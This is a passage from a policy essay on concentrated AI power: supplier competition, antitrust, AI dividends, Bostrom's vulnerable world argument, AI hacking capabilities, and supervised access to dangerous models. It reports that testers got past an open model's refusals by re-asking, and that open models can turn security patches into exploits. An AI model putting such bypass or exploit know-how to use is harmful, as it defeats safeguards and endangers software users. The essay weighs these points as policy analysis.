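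The US Defense Department already has several AI suppliers. It signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Having several suppliers protects a government against a disloyal company, but it also lets the government replace a company that refuses its terms, as the Department's dispute with Anthropic showed. A government that can switch suppliers can avoid a contract's limits, which weakens Forethought's argument that contracts would be hard to undermine because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. Limits on government use of AI therefore have to be in law as well as in contracts.

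### Competition law and switching

Having several suppliers helps only if customers can move between them. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers, and from 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge them for switching. But a customer whose software depends on Nvidia's CUDA or on tools specific to one cloud will still have to rewrite it to switch.

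Competition law has also begun to reach AI applications. In September 2025 the American judge in the Google search case barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser.

A stronger remedy would be to separate cloud companies from their AI laboratories, so that Google's cloud had no reason to favour Google's models. Legislators could also require cloud companies to serve every developer on equal terms, as they did with the railroads. Both remedies would help developers that rent computing power from cloud companies, such as Anthropic.

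Antitrust cases are slow, however. The US government sued Google over search in October 2020 and got its remedy almost five years later. If a case against an AI company took as long, the market would have changed greatly by the time it ended. Separating companies also wouldn't make frontier training any cheaper, so only a handful might still be able to afford it. And competition protects customers more than citizens. If a government wanted to buy surveillance software, the public would be better protected by a single company that refused to sell it than by ten competing for the contract.

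### A share of the income

Access to a good model doesn't replace a lost wage. Governments could tax AI companies' profits, or tax data centres, which are harder to move abroad than profits. A public fund could own shares in the companies and pay everyone a dividend.

For now these would raise very little. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly $110 billion a year at recent rates, so a 10% levy on their revenue would come to about $32 for each American. A tax on Anthropic's operating profit would currently raise nothing. But if AI did all the work Americans are now paid for, which accounts for about 60% of a $30 trillion economy, a 10% levy would come to over $5,000 each.

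Alaska's experience shows that such a claim might not be secure. Since 1982 a state fund built on oil money has paid nearly every resident a dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the next year Alaska's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget like any other spending. Alaskans could at least vote out the politicians responsible, and people who lived entirely on an AI dividend would need that power even more.

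Companies can also change their promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns and said that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company. That stake may prove very valuable, but the investors' gains are no longer capped.

Public ownership could even concentrate power. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, the president gained influence over the company, while ordinary Americans received neither shares nor votes. An independent fund or individually owned shares would spread the benefits more widely. An income of their own also gives people some political power, because they can use it to pay for newspapers, lawyers and political parties.

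### Would spreading AI spread the means of harm?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main argument against spreading powerful technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation by default. If anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from common materials, for example, ordinary policing could not have stopped everyone who wanted to use one. Bostrom thinks surviving such an invention might require surveillance of nearly everybody and effective global governance.

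His argument depends on how many people have the technology. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 0.002% with 20 people and 63% with a million.

Hacking is the best test so far of whether AI works like this. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. The defenders' head start over the public lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed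 some requests to a weaker model.

More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

This is somewhat reassuring, because most of the newly recorded flaws have not led to attacks, and defenders can fix a flaw only after somebody finds it. But the total has doubled, so at a constant rate of 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's.

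Fixing flaws is also slower than finding them, so a head start does little good if maintainers don't have time to use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-discovered flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

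Open-weight models limit how long any head start can last. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that the leading open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Their safeguards hardly slowed the testers, who got past refusals from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro by asking again a few times. In October Epoch AI reported that another open model, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

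The most dangerous abilities may take longer to spread. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will match the jump that came with Mythos.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change tactics within a week, as a criminal gang can.

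Software is also a favourable case for openness, because one fix can protect everyone who installs it. Protection against a new biological virus can't be distributed to a whole population that easily. If AI could help an amateur make such a virus, the low rate of attacks on software would not show that openness was safe, and there would be a good case for withholding that ability from the public.

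But restricting access is dangerous too. Anthropic decided who got Mythos first, and the National Security Agency was soon using it too. For a while, only a small group could use it to look for weaknesses in everybody else's computers. Forethought considers access by a single actor the worst case for a coup. Bostrom's remedy would make this danger worse, since a government able to watch everyone would be very hard to remove.

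A sensible compromise is to give dangerous abilities to many supervised holders. In the earlier example, going from one holder to twenty ends the monopoly and raises the risk only from 0.0001% to 0.002% a year. Forethought suggests giving access to auditors, government AI safety institutes, and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, with several parties monitoring how each holder uses the model. Hospitals and software maintainers could get narrower tools for defence.

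Supervised access would not work if one official chose all the holders and could cut any of them off. It would also work only until an open model caught up, unless governments restricted open releases as well. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing models doesn't cover open ones. An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers anyway. Supervised access therefore makes most sense for a few exceptionally dangerous abilities, while most models remain open. Restricting everything that might help a criminal would give the owners a permanent excuse to keep the best AI for themselves.

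### Which proposals depend on one another?

Few of these proposals would achieve much alone:

| Proposal | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Open weights | Developers willing to publish, and affordable compute |
| Public compute | Chips, steady funding and good open models |
| Access for courts and the opposition | A legal right, and machines the government can't monitor |
| Several suppliers | Competing developers, and laws that bind all of them |
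| Limits on command | Auditors with full access, and courts that leaders obey |
| A share of AI income | A state able to tax the owners, and voters able to make it pay |
| Supervised access to dangerous models | Independently chosen holders, and limits on open release of the same abilities |

Open weights and public compute form the most useful pair. Together they let a court or newspaper use a good model that no company can switch off. Open models alone mainly help organisations that can afford servers, and the operators of a public data centre without open models have to buy access from the same closed developers as everyone else.

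Open weights conflict with supervised access, because nobody can supervise the use of a model that anyone can download. Legislators would have to decide which few abilities are dangerous enough to withhold, preferably with advice from people who don't profit from withholding them.

Most of the other proposals require a legislature that can pass laws the owners oppose and courts that can enforce those laws. A later government could repeal an audit law or end a public data centre's funding, but it couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already copied.
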